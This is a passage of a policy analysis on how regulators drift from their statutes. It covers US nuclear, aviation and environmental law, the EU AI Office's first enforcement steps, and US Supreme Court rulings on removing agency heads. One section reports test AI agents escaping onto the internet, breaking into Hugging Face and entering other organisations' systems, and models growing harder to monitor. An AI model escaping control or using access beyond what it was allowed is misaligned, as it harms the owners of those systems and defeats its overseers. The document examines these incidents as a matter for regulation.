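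The AEC was among the first agencies to test NEPA. Its rules of December 1970 relied on environmental assessments by other agencies. Its licensing boards would consider environmental issues only if somebody raised them, and only from March 1971. AEC officials feared that fuller reviews would delay new plants, and they thought nuclear power was good for the environment. Opponents of the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland sued the agency. In July 1971, less than nineteen months after NEPA took effect, the appeals court in Washington ruled that the AEC's reading "makes a mockery of the Act". Schlesinger, who had just become chairman, decided not to appeal.

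That decision showed agencies that judges would enforce the Act, and campaigners used it constantly. The Council on Environmental Quality, a White House body, issued guidance and then, in 1978, regulations. Under the regulations, a final statement should normally be shorter than 150 pages, or 300 for unusually complex proposals. Agencies largely ignored these limits. The council reported in 2020 that final statements from 2013 to 2018 averaged 661 pages, and half were longer than 447. Reviews that ended between 2010 and 2018 took four and a half years on average, with a median of about three and a half.

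Agencies wrote long statements largely because they expected to defend them in court, where a judge might reject a statement for leaving out an effect but never for including too many. Bueno de Mesquita and Stephenson's model, in which agencies put too much effort into the work that an overseer can see, predicts this behaviour. The model also suggests that a page limit in a regulation failed because obeying it would have made an agency easier to sue.

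The averages need careful reading because fewer than 1% of the federal actions that NEPA covers need a full environmental impact statement, and a review may take years because a project lacks money or its sponsor redesigns it. It is also hard to say whether a long statement goes against the Act's purpose. Some probably improved projects or stopped bad ones. But if the Act was meant to make officials think before acting, a document that nobody in charge can read in full serves that aim rather poorly.

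In 2023, as part of a deal to raise the government's debt limit, Congress wrote the old limits of 150 and 300 pages into the Act and added a two-year deadline for full statements. Appendices do not count towards the page limits, so an agency that still fears a lawsuit can move its analysis there.

The Supreme Court addressed that fear more directly in May 2025, in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*. A federal board had approved an 88-mile railway to carry crude oil out of a remote part of Utah, after a review of more than 3,600 pages. The appeals court in Washington found the review inadequate because the board had not sufficiently examined the extra oil drilling and refining that the railway might cause. All eight justices who took part disagreed. The majority said that courts had turned a modest law into a much larger one. It held that an agency need not study the effects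 of separate projects it does not regulate, and told judges to give agencies substantial deference on how much detail to include.

The White House council had by then withdrawn its regulations, after a presidential order and court rulings that cast doubt on its power to make them. Each agency therefore had to write its own procedures. In July 2026 the NRC proposed to study only effects it has the power to prevent, which generally means radiation and security. Its reviews would exclude other effects, such as dust and noise, according to Mondaq's *NRC Proposes Sweeping NEPA Overhaul* (2026).

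That proposal seems to go beyond the ruling. The drilling in Utah would have been a separate project from the railway, whereas the dust and noise come from building and running the nuclear plant itself. If the proposal survives in court, the NRC's reviews will in one respect be narrower than those its predecessor proposed in 1970, which at least let people raise other environmental issues at a hearing.

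Some of the loosening began before the change of government. In April 2026 the NRC exempted more routine decisions from environmental assessments, under a rule it had proposed in July 2024, while Biden was president. National Law Review's *NRC Amends and Expands NEPA Categorical Exclusions for Routine Licensing Actions* (2026) notes that this rule was separate from Trump's order.

### Direction, speed and cause

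The table compares the three histories.

| | Nuclear safety | Aircraft certification | Environmental review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction | Lax at first, then stricter from about 1971, and looser since 2024 | Steadily more delegation until 2018, then partly reversed | Narrow for about a year, then broader for decades, and narrower since 2023 |
| Fastest change | An 18-month deadline to rewrite the regulations | A reform law 21 months after the second crash | A court ruling within 19 months of the Act |
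| Slowest change | The cost test, from 1970 to 1988 | The move from individual designees to company units, over about fifty years | The growth of the documents, over about forty years |
| Main causes | Public distrust, an accident, industry complaints, a new president | Too few staff, pressure from industry and Congress, two crashes | Lawsuits, agencies' fear of lawsuits, then Congress and the Supreme Court |

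In each case, officials changed their practice a great deal while the statutory wording stayed almost the same. The AEC of 1956 and the NRC of 1980 regulated differently under the same standard of "adequate protection". Still, because Congress wrote "adequate protection" and never mentioned cost, judges in 1987 could stop the NRC from weighing costs against basic safety, and that limit remains. The power to delegate aircraft certification and the duty to write a "detailed statement" on environmental impact had no comparable limit.

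The slow changes drew less attention than the fast ones but may have mattered more. Nobody voted for environmental impact statements to reach 661 pages. Congress never chose between 1958 and 2018 to have Boeing select the people who checked its designs, though it approved several of the steps that led there. Each step was lawful and seemed sensible to the people who took it. Officials reviewing their own recent decisions would probably have missed the trend, because they would have compared each year with the previous one rather than with the original arrangement.

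Lax regulation was tightened quickly in two of the three cases, but only after serious accidents. Three Mile Island wrecked a reactor without killing anyone at the time, while the 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people. No comparable event prompted officials to loosen excessive regulation. Complaints about cost built up for fifteen years before the NRC adopted its first cost test, and for much longer before Congress put limits on environmental impact statements. Disasters changed policy faster than companies' complaints did, even though the companies complained sooner. This runs against the expectation that a few well-organised companies would get strict rules loosened faster than a scattered public would get lax ones tightened. A safety law for AI cannot rely on accidents to correct lax regulation, since the first one might be too large to learn from, or its cause too unclear for people to agree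 on.

### Why these cases cannot give a rate of failure

All three histories contain large departures from an original purpose, but this does not mean that most safety laws go wrong. People write about these regimes because something dramatic happened to them. Suppose officials stray badly from the purpose of 10 out of 100 safety laws. If historians write about 8 of those failures and only 2 of the 90 successes, 80% of the histories will describe failure when the true rate is 10%. The real figures are unknown because nobody has a complete list of safety laws with an agreed verdict on each.

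These three cases are not independent either. The AEC and its successor appear in two of them, and the same president's orders affected both of those cases in 2025. All three come from the United States, where courts and presidents have unusual power over regulators. The cases are therefore better evidence of how a rule's purpose can get lost than of how often that happens.

American regulation of lead in the air kept to its original purpose. The Clean Air Act of 1970 tells the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to set air-quality limits that protect public health with an adequate margin of safety. In 1980 the D.C. Circuit held that the EPA could not consider cost in setting these limits, a ruling the court later relied on in the dispute over backfits. The Supreme Court unanimously confirmed the principle in 2001. The EPA set its first limit for lead in 1978, under President Carter, at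 1.5 micrograms per cubic metre. Thirty years later, under President George W. Bush, it cut the limit to 0.15 because research had shown that much smaller amounts harm children's brains. Officials from a different party had applied the same words more strictly as the evidence changed, as the drafters of a safety law would hope. However, the EPA had let its required five-yearly reviews lapse, and it carried out the review that led to the cut only after an environmental group sued.

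## The first years of AI regulators and safety institutes

AI regulators have had months to depart from their statutes, compared with decades for regulators of nuclear power and aircraft. Britain and the United States set up the first AI safety institutes in November 2023, and the EU's AI Office could not enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models until 2 August 2026. Much has still changed, but politicians made most of the changes, rather than the officials who apply the rules.

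### A year of dialogue

Model providers' duties began to apply in August 2025, a year before the European Commission could enforce them. In the meantime, the AI Office held "technical compliance dialogues" with companies about how they assess and reduce risks. The Commission, in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, calls these dialogues "a first tool of choice" and reserves its formal powers for cases where they are insufficient.

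Dialogue depends on the company's goodwill, and this limited the European Commission in spring 2026. Anthropic had given only selected partners access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model whose hacking abilities alarmed governments. The Commission held four or five meetings with Anthropic without getting access, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. Britain's AI Security Institute had already tested the model, although it has no statutory powers. OpenAI offered the Commission access to its own cybersecurity model without being asked. IAPP reported that a Commission spokesman promised to obtain access to Mythos, if needed, once the enforcement powers began.

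The legislature chose to delay the powers by a year, so none of this was drift. But it shows that a regulator with a detailed statute can get less information from companies than an institute they trust.

### How many people

The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when the EU AI Act's enforcement powers began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) cites slightly different figures from a Commission official, who counted 145 people in the whole AI Office, with 38 on the safety team and 34 on regulation and compliance. If the strictest duties fall on about 15 companies, the safety team has two or three people per company, and those people also have other work.

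The Commission has asked for 38 more staff. Fortune (2026) described the expansion as under way, but Soares reports that it still depended on the EU's 2027 budget. The requests so far have been for more staff, but a government can weaken a law by underfunding its regulator, without amending the law or making a decision that anyone could challenge.

### The first requests for information

The AI Office gained its powers during a crisis. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, an American platform where developers share models. Anthropic then disclosed that its models had entered the systems of three organisations during tests. Both companies told the Commission before they told the public, according to officials cited in Foo (2026).

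Researchers and campaigners had already urged the Commission in a letter to use its new powers "with confidence and resolve". Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the groups behind the letter, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years. She wanted the AI Office to concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models, and not to neglect biological risks just because no accident had yet drawn attention to them.

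The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after it gained the power to do so. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers, gives that date in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq gives 29 August, which must be too late, because Borak (2026) reported on 26 August that a Commission spokesman had confirmed the requests. The later date may come from a LinkedIn post that weekend by Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, which Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) quotes.

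Mondaq describes two sets of requests:

- Developers of some of the most advanced models had to explain how they secure them, how they use independent evaluators, and how they monitor models already on the market.
- More than 30 companies had to explain how they comply with copyright law and supply summaries of their training data. The AI Office picked companies that had neither published a summary nor taken part in its informal dialogues.

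Borak and Boursorama use the figure of 30 for all the requests combined. On Mondaq's account, the AI Office used its discretion much as the pollution inspectors in Gujarat did, looking first where it had the most reason for doubt. A company that ignores a request or gives a misleading answer risks the same maximum fine as one that breaks its safety duties.

Virkkunen called a special meeting of the Act's scientific panel on 9 October to discuss models that had escaped control. A few days later, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. Constantin (2026) wrote in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that the AI Office had found the documents both companies volunteered to be insufficient, but relied on the Euronews report and could not confirm it independently.

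It may have been too strong to call the AI Office's inquiry an "investigation". On 6 November the Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions, and Virkkunen then told journalists in Lisbon that opening investigations was also possible (ECO, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026). The companies had reported incidents, as the Act requires, but the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the new questions covered the number of incidents, their effects in Europe and the changes each company had made since. The Commission also asked about reports that the newest models are becoming harder to monitor.

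In mid-October, Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* noted that the Commission had found no breach and imposed no penalty. A second open letter, which Uuk summarised in late November, still called on it to go beyond requests and use evaluations, fines and, if necessary, removal of models from the market. The letter also urged the EU to build its capacity to check what companies report, because the heaviest duties depend on the companies' own declarations. The Commission has started to do this by building secure environments where it can test models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).

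This record does not yet show bureaucratic drift in either direction. Three weeks is quick for a first formal step, and four months is not long for a regulator to go without a fine. If the AI Office never brings a case, outsiders would struggle to tell whether the reason was good compliance, too few staff or fear of American retaliation. When the Commission fined Google €890 million in July under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened serious consequences.

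### When a test escapes

It is also disputed whether the Act covers the July incidents. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. Hardwareluxx reports that specialists therefore doubt it covers the incidents. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* took a different view. The official said the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that they would apply if a model escaped and affected the EU market, as the official said had happened with Hugging Face.

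The exemption contains no such condition, so the official's reading relies heavily on the rules' purpose. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists AI acting outside human control among the risks the rules address. A model that attacks strangers' computers creates that risk whether or not anyone has started selling it.

Parts of the text also support the Commission. Article 55 requires companies to assess risks that may stem from a model's "development", as well as from its sale or use. An official could also argue that a test became a real-world one when it reached a real company's servers, even by accident. According to Stan, one of the two OpenAI models was Sol, the company's flagship at the time. If Sol was already on the European market during the test, an exemption for work done before release would be harder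 to invoke.

The companies could reply that the legislature exempted testing to protect research, and that officials cannot cancel the exemption whenever a test goes wrong. They could also ask how an attack on an American platform affected the European market. The November questions about effects in Europe may have been partly an attempt to find out.

If a court sided with the companies, the failure would be governance misspecification, because the drafters used the moment of sale as a proxy for when danger begins, but these models were already dangerous in the laboratory. If the Commission won, its reading would seem faithful to the Act's safety aim, though a company could fairly say it extends the text. Later officials would also have to apply a vague test, because "affecting the EU market" could cover every model that escapes onto the internet or almost none.

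### The Omnibus

Legislators, rather than the AI Office, have made the largest change to the AI Act so far. The Act's duties for high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess credit, were due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amending law, the AI Omnibus, postponed them to 2 December 2027. It also postponed the duties for high-risk systems inside regulated products, such as machinery, by a year to 2 August 2028. According to National Law Review, the Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first of these duties would have applied.

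MLex's *EU's digital chief backs AI Act timeline, spurs standard setters* reports that in September 2025 Virkkunen opposed delaying the Act but insisted that technical standards and national authorities had to be ready. They were not ready, and in November the Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the delay in the Omnibus. The Parliament that passed the Omnibus had been elected in June 2024, after its predecessor passed the Act. The delay is therefore a candidate for coalitional drift under the definition used here.

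But the delay could also help carry out what legislators originally agreed. Without it, companies would have had to meet broad duties before the standards explaining them were published, and regulators in 27 countries might have interpreted those duties differently. For anyone who thinks the Act exists to protect people from bad decisions by machines, the delay means sixteen more months without that protection. A second postponement, after the standards are ready, would be much stronger evidence of drift than the first.

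The Omnibus left the duties for the most capable models unchanged and made the Act stricter in one respect. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). The Omnibus also put the AI Office in charge of supervising many AI systems whose provider built the underlying model. According to a Council of the EU document, the AI Office remains part of the Commission and does not have to meet the same independence requirements as the national authorities that supervise other AI systems.

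### Two institutes with new names

Neither the British nor the American institute was created by statute, so ministers could change what they did with little more than an announcement.

Britain's Conservative government founded the AI Safety Institute, and Labour kept it after winning power in 2024. In February 2025 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, renamed it the AI Security Institute. His department said the institute would focus on risks with security implications, including chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child abuse images, and not on bias or freedom of speech. The institute also gained a team on criminal misuse, run jointly with the Home Office.

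The institute mostly continued its technical work on severe risks, including testing new models such as Mythos. In July 2025 it launched a £15 million fund for research on alignment, which means getting AI systems to do what their developers intend, so loss of control remained part of its work despite the new name. The changes in 2025 were a loss mainly for people who wanted the institute to study discrimination.

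The American changes went further. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report their safety tests to the government if they trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. President Trump revoked the order on his first day in office, less than fifteen months after Biden signed it. The 10^26 proxy was made for this federal rule, but California, New York and Illinois have since written it into their own laws.

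In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. CAISI would be the industry's main government contact for voluntary testing, assess foreign AI systems, and oppose foreign regulation it considered burdensome. Wired had already reported that the institute's new agreement with outside researchers dropped references to AI safety and fairness and made "reducing ideological bias" a priority.

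Testing for dangerous capabilities continued here too, with cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons still in CAISI's remit. In September 2025 OpenAI reported that CAISI's testers had found two security flaws in one of OpenAI's products, which the company then fixed. The same month, CAISI published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek that covered their performance, their security and how often they repeated the Chinese government's narratives. The earlier institute might well have done the security tests, but the interest in propaganda and in competition with China reflected the new government's priorities.

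This is a nearly pure case of coalitional drift, because new politicians with different aims redirected the agency, and its staff do not seem to have resisted or exceeded their instructions. The agency had no statute, so the case is a weak test of whether a statute can hold officials to its purpose.

### The September accord

Federal policy since then has mostly discouraged binding rules. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that he has also dismissed the existential risks of AI as a "hoax".

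On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed an accord on advanced AI at the White House. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) that the companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court.

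The accord gives officials nothing to enforce, so they can hardly drift from it. It will last as long as the companies find it useful or a president is willing to embarrass those that abandon it. For this administration it was still a move towards more oversight, and it followed a summer of public incidents. The incidents may also have influenced voters. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, partly because of concerns about AI and data centres, according to voter surveys that Uuk cites. The new Congress could pass a statute to replace the accord, but the president could veto it, which would leave the accord as the only federal commitment.

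### New York rewrites its law

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December only after legislators agreed to amend it, a common practice in the state. She signed the amendments in March 2026. The table compares the two versions.

| | Bill passed in June 2025 | Law as amended in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Main companies covered | Those that had spent over $100 million on computation to train frontier models | Those with over $500 million in yearly revenue that train frontier models |
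| Release of dangerous models | Banned if the model would create an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm | No such ban |
| Harm that defines the worst risks | At least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
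| State bodies involved | The attorney general and the homeland security division | The attorney general and a new office in the Department of Financial Services |

The loss of the ban matters most. The June bill would have let an attorney general argue in court that a model was too dangerous to release, while the amended law lets her argue that the company failed to publish its safety framework, follow it or report an incident. A law meant partly to keep dangerous models off the market became one that makes developers disclose their practices. The lower harm threshold makes the law stricter only by widening the set of risks that companies must describe.

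This is still not drift, because the governor's signature was part of enactment. The coalition behind the law therefore includes her, and later officials should be faithful to the March 2026 bargain. The legislators who voted in June 2025 may feel they lost, but they lost in negotiation, before any official had applied the law.

The choice of the Department of Financial Services could matter more than the penalties. The department supervises banks and insurers, so it has experience examining reluctant companies, though little experience with AI. From January 2027 its head will share responsibility for the law with the attorney general. The governor appoints the department's head with the state senate's consent, while voters elect the attorney general, so the two will answer to different people. The department's office can add reporting duties by regulation, so determined leadership there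 could recover some of what the amendments removed, but it could not restore the ban.

### Ordinary adjustments or early weakening

The events of these years fit a reassuring interpretation fairly well. Legislators often revise complicated laws before they take effect. The European delay has an end date, the duties for the most capable models started on time, and the AI Office used its powers within a month. Both renamed institutes still test models for the dangers that worried their founders most. Some changes made the rules stricter, including the ban on intimate images and the new Illinois law, which requires audits.

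The US government stopped requiring reports of safety tests. New York gave up its power to stop a release and cut its fines by 90%, and California's legislators had already removed compulsory audits from SB 53 before passing it. In each case, companies kept any duty they had to describe their precautions, but governments gave up power to judge those precautions or punish failure. If this continues, the laws could remain fully in force but do little more than produce documents.

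The second story is persuasive about the United States, at least before the summer of 2026. It is less persuasive about the EU, where the Commission can still reject a company's methods, and less still about Britain. Nearly all the weakening of rules came from elected politicians who openly changed or withdrew them, usually before they had applied to anyone, rather than from officials misapplying them. Protecting an agency from political pressure would not have prevented this, because the pressure was on the legislature and the governor.

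The record is also too short to be good evidence about rare failures. Suppose an AI regulator has a one in ten chance each year of departing seriously from its law's purpose. It would have about a 97% chance of getting through its first four months without a departure, but only about a 4% chance of getting through thirty years. The AI Office's clean start therefore does little to show whether it is a very reliable regulator or a fairly unreliable one.

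The AI Office also gained its enforcement powers in unusual circumstances, within weeks of the most publicised AI incidents so far and while campaigners and journalists were asking how it would use them. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission was similarly strict after the Three Mile Island accident. The AI Office's conduct in a year when nothing has gone wrong and companies are complaining about paperwork would be a better guide to how it will act in 2040.

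The people in charge have hardly changed. Ursula von der Leyen led the European Commission when it proposed the AI Act in 2021, and she still leads it. The next Commission, due to take office in late 2029, will probably be the first under a president who had no part in proposing the Act.

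## Independence from politicians and review by courts

Legislators who fear what later politicians will do to a law have traditionally made the regulator's leaders hard to dismiss and let judges decide what the law means. In June 2026 the US Supreme Court ended protection from dismissal for the leaders of most federal agencies. Courts can still review regulators' decisions, but this restrains strict officials much more than lax ones.

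### How removal protection was meant to work

For-cause removal protection means a president may dismiss an official only for stated reasons. The best-known American example was the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which Congress created in 1914 to police unfair competition. Its five commissioners serve staggered seven-year terms, and no more than three may belong to the same party. The statute let the president remove them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office", so a policy disagreement was not enough.

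These rules were meant to slow political change at the agency without stopping it. With five seats and seven-year terms, a seat opens about every 17 months, so a president who waited for terms to expire would fill roughly three seats in four years. The party limit also left room for two commissioners from outside the president's party, who could read the agency's files and publish dissents. Under a safety law, such members might be the first to report that the majority had stopped enforcing it.

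President Franklin Roosevelt fired one commissioner, William Humphrey, in 1933 because he wanted someone more sympathetic to the New Deal. Humphrey died before the courts settled the matter, and his heirs won his back pay. In *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), a unanimous Supreme Court upheld the protection. It reasoned that officials cannot be relied on to resist someone who can fire them at will. Congress then created many more agencies on the same plan, including the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

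The protection was never complete, because presidents usually choose an agency's chair and influence its budget. The FTC's priorities shifted between the Bush, Obama, Trump and Biden administrations even while its commissioners were protected.

### *Trump v. Slaughter*

In March 2025 President Trump fired the FTC's two remaining Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He did not accuse them of misconduct but said their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. The Supreme Court held 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* on 29 June 2026 that the Constitution allowed this, and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*.

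Trump did not need the firings to control the FTC. Its Democratic chair had already resigned, as chairs customarily do, and Republicans would have held three of the five seats once the Senate confirmed her replacement. The firings removed the people inside the agency who were most likely to object.

Chief Justice Roberts based the majority's argument on accountability. He reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to one president so that voters know whom to blame, and that a president cannot answer for officials he cannot remove. He added that insulating an agency from the president does not free it from politics, because Congress tends to gain the influence the president loses. The FTC writes binding rules, judges cases and sues companies for large penalties, all of which the majority considered executive power.

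Justice Sotomayor replied for the dissenters that government needs continuity, expertise and impartial decisions as well as accountability to the president, and that Congress and presidents had balanced these aims for well over a century. She argued that the other safeguards depend on removal protection. Without it, she said, a president can get round a limit on members from one party by firing everyone from the other party, and can cut short any fixed term.

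Both sides identify a real danger for a law meant to last decades. A president who can dismiss officials can correct an agency that has drifted from the law, but can also cause the drift. This is the trade-off Horn and Shepsle described. The accountability argument seems weakest for rare catastrophes, since voters may not notice years of neglect, and the president responsible may have left office before anything goes wrong. The dissent's trust in protected experts also has limits. Members of the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) had the same protection from dismissal as the FTC's, yet AEC officials tried to hide a worrying test of emergency cooling.

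The ruling also leaves the agencies' powers in place. When the Supreme Court strikes down a removal protection, it normally keeps the rest of the statute. Justice Gorsuch, who agreed with the result, doubted that Congress would have given these agencies so much power had it known that presidents would control them. Taking that power back could require two-thirds of both houses, because a president can veto the bill, whereas a simple majority may have been enough to delegate it.

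The worked example from the formal models gives a rough idea of the loss. Suppose hostile governments hold office a third of the time. The coalition loses 4 a year with a protected agency whose ideal is 5, the same as with the fixed rule, and an average of 6 with an agency that follows each government. If the coalition chose the protected agency and a court later removed the protection, its average annual loss would therefore rise from 4 to 6. Drafters could guard against this by making certain powers lapse if the protection ends, though a hostile president might then attack the protection to destroy the powers.

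### The exception for the Federal Reserve

On the same day, the Supreme Court ruled the other way on the Federal Reserve, the American central bank. President Trump had tried to fire Lisa Cook, one of its governors, over allegations that she had committed mortgage fraud before taking office. No president had previously tried to fire a governor in the bank's 111-year history. In *Trump v. Cook* (2026), the Court voted five to four to let her stay in office while the case continued.

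The Court decided the application on the narrow ground that Cook had not received proper notice or a chance to answer the charges. It also held that judges may review the president's reasons, and that "cause" must meet a substantial threshold. The reasons must suggest that the governor is unfit for the post, and a wish for a more agreeable replacement does not count. The Court reasoned that if any past misstep could serve as a pretext for removal, governors would have that in mind whenever they voted.

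The justices distinguished the Federal Reserve from the FTC by its history. Congress chartered the First Bank of the United States in 1791 and the Second in 1816, and kept both largely free of presidential control. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) describes the Federal Reserve as the only exception so far to the rule in *Slaughter*. It suggests that the Court might look for similar founding-era precedents when other officials claim protection from removal. Justice Barrett, who dissented, saw "serious tension" between the two decisions.

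### What a federal AI regulator could still have

A federal AI regulator has no obvious precedent in the 1790s. If Congress created one with power to write rules, fine developers and sue them, the president could almost certainly dismiss its leaders at will. The table shows the legal status of other arrangements after *Slaughter*.

| Kind of body or official | Possible role under an AI safety law | Protection from dismissal |
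|---|---|---|
| Regulatory commission | Writes rules, brings cases, imposes penalties | None for its leaders |
| Investigative body | Tests models and reports to Congress | Undecided |
| Specialised court | Hears appeals against the regulator | Undecided |
| Lower-ranking officers and career staff | Evaluate models and prepare decisions | Existing protections stand for now |
| State agency | Enforces state law | Unaffected by the ruling |

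The investigative body looks like the most useful of the undecided options. The majority contrasted the power to sue with powers to investigate and inform, which an earlier case had treated as assistance to Congress. A body protected from dismissal by the president might therefore be allowed to test frontier models and publish the results, while a regulator without that protection decided how to respond. The president could still ignore the findings, but could not so easily prevent them. But the idea is legally uncertain. Sotomayor listed the Chemical Safety Board, which investigates chemical disasters, among the agencies likely to lose their independence.

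Protection for staff is uncertain too. Jones Day (2026), a law firm, notes that the ruling does not directly address lower-ranking officers or civil servants but could be used to argue that the president may dismiss them as well. Presidents can also move posts out of the protected civil service by reclassifying them as policy jobs. Gorsuch cited a 2026 rule that extends this exception to tens of thousands more positions. An AI regulator would depend heavily on a few skilled evaluators, so removing their protection could matter as much as removing the commissioners'.

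Congress keeps other forms of influence. The Senate can refuse to confirm a nominee, and both houses control the budget. Congress can also write more of the law's content into the statute, though this makes it harder to update. State legislatures may still protect their own officials, because *Slaughter* concerns the powers of the federal president.

Older laws do not benefit from this choice. Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) reports that Congress created many agencies after 1935 assuming they would have some independence from the White House. The drafters of those laws relied on a safeguard that the Supreme Court had unanimously approved, and it lasted 91 years. The drafters of an AI law have no guarantee that the constitutional rules they rely on will last longer.

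### The AI Office inside the Commission

The EU has more freedom to protect regulators from politicians, but it placed the AI Office inside the European Commission's department for digital policy instead of making it an independent authority. Many of the Office's staff, including technology specialists, work on fixed-term contracts. They take instructions from their superiors, and the Commission itself holds the power to fine model providers.

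The EU treaties forbid commissioners from taking instructions from any government, which gives the AI Office some protection from national ministers. The office has no comparable protection from the commissioners, who are also responsible for trade and industrial policy. If the Commission feared American tariffs, it could delay a strong case against an American developer without amending the AI Act or dismissing anyone.

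By contrast, the national authorities that enforce the Act's other rules must use their powers "independently, impartially and without bias". EU law gives stronger safeguards to data protection authorities, some of which also supervise AI systems. They must be completely independent, and a government may dismiss their members only for serious misconduct or because they no longer qualify for the post.

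The Court of Justice enforced this kind of protection in 2014, when it held that Hungary had broken EU law by ending its data protection supervisor's term early as the country replaced the office with a new authority. The judges reasoned that a supervisor who could lose office this way might start obeying the government in advance. This reasoning is close to the American court's in *Humphrey's Executor* and *Cook*, but in the EU it protects an ordinary regulator as well as central bankers.

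An independent EU agency for AI would also face a legal obstacle. Since its 1958 *Meroni* judgment, the Court of Justice has limited how much discretion EU institutions may give to outside bodies. It relaxed that limit in 2014, when it let the EU's securities regulator ban certain financial trades in emergencies, because the law closely defined that power and courts could review its use. An AI agency could probably test models and apply detailed criteria, but letting it change the compute threshold as it saw fit would be legally riskier. Legislators in both Brussels and Washington therefore find it hardest to give an agency both independence and broad discretion.

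### Who decides what the words mean

Judges can limit how far officials reinterpret a law even if politicians choose the officials. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), fishing companies challenged a rule that made them pay for federal observers on their boats. The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in that case, so judges must now find the best reading of an unclear statute rather than defer to an agency's reasonable reading.

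The Court recognised that some statutes deliberately leave a choice to the agency, either by telling it to define a term or by using flexible words such as "appropriate" or "reasonable". The judge then checks whether the agency stayed within its powers and reasoned sensibly. In *Cook*, the Supreme Court applied the same principle to the president, who has discretion over removals but must stay within limits that judges identify.

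The exact wording of an AI law therefore matters more than it did under Chevron. Suppose one draft covers "models that pose a serious risk to public safety", while another covers models that the regulator "considers it appropriate to include" because of such a risk. Under the first draft, a court would settle what counts as a serious risk, and a later government that disagreed would need Congress to change the law. Under the second, each new regulator could cover different models as long as it gave good reasons. After *Slaughter*, that regulator answers to the president, so the current administration would largely decide which models to include.

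The first draft offers better protection against coalitional drift, but it could make governance misspecification worse if the court's reading suited the models of 2028 but not those of 2045. It also gives more influence to judges, who are later officials too and may see a law's purpose differently from its drafters. Judges' decisions tend to change more slowly than an agency's, because judges have secure jobs, must give reasons and usually follow earlier cases. For example, the Sixth Circuit's 2025 ruling on broadband should make it much harder for the next Democratic commission to return to the 2015 position.

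Flexible wording in a statute may still not authorize an agency's most important decisions. Under the major questions doctrine, which the Supreme Court applied in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), an agency that claims extraordinary power must point to clear authority for it. A regulator that banned the release of a major AI model under a general power to take "appropriate measures" might lose in court for that reason. Drafters who want officials to have such a power should name it in the statute. The doctrine does much less to correct an agency that claims too little power.

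Judges defer to officials more on facts than on what a law means, as the Supreme Court did on environmental reviews in *Seven County*. The Court of Justice makes a similar distinction. It has the final say on what "adequate" cybersecurity means in the AI Act, and normally interprets EU laws according to their purpose, but it gives the Commission some latitude in complex technical assessments. In *Tetra Laval*, a 2005 merger case, it said judges must still check whether the evidence is accurate, reliable and complete, and whether it supports the Commission's conclusion. A low estimate of AI risk that an official had invented could fail that test if someone managed to bring the case to court.

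### Why lax decisions escape review

A company that receives a strict order usually has the right and the money to challenge it. But if officials take no action against a dangerous model, there may be no order to challenge and nobody with the right to sue.

The leading American case on decisions not to enforce is *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985). Prisoners sentenced to death asked the Food and Drug Administration to act against the use of unapproved drugs in lethal injections. The agency refused, and the Supreme Court held that courts should presume they cannot review such a decision. The Court reasoned that an agency must decide how to spend limited resources, and that it does not use its coercive power against anyone when it refuses to act. In *Slaughter*, the Court likewise treated the choice of when to sue as central to executive power.

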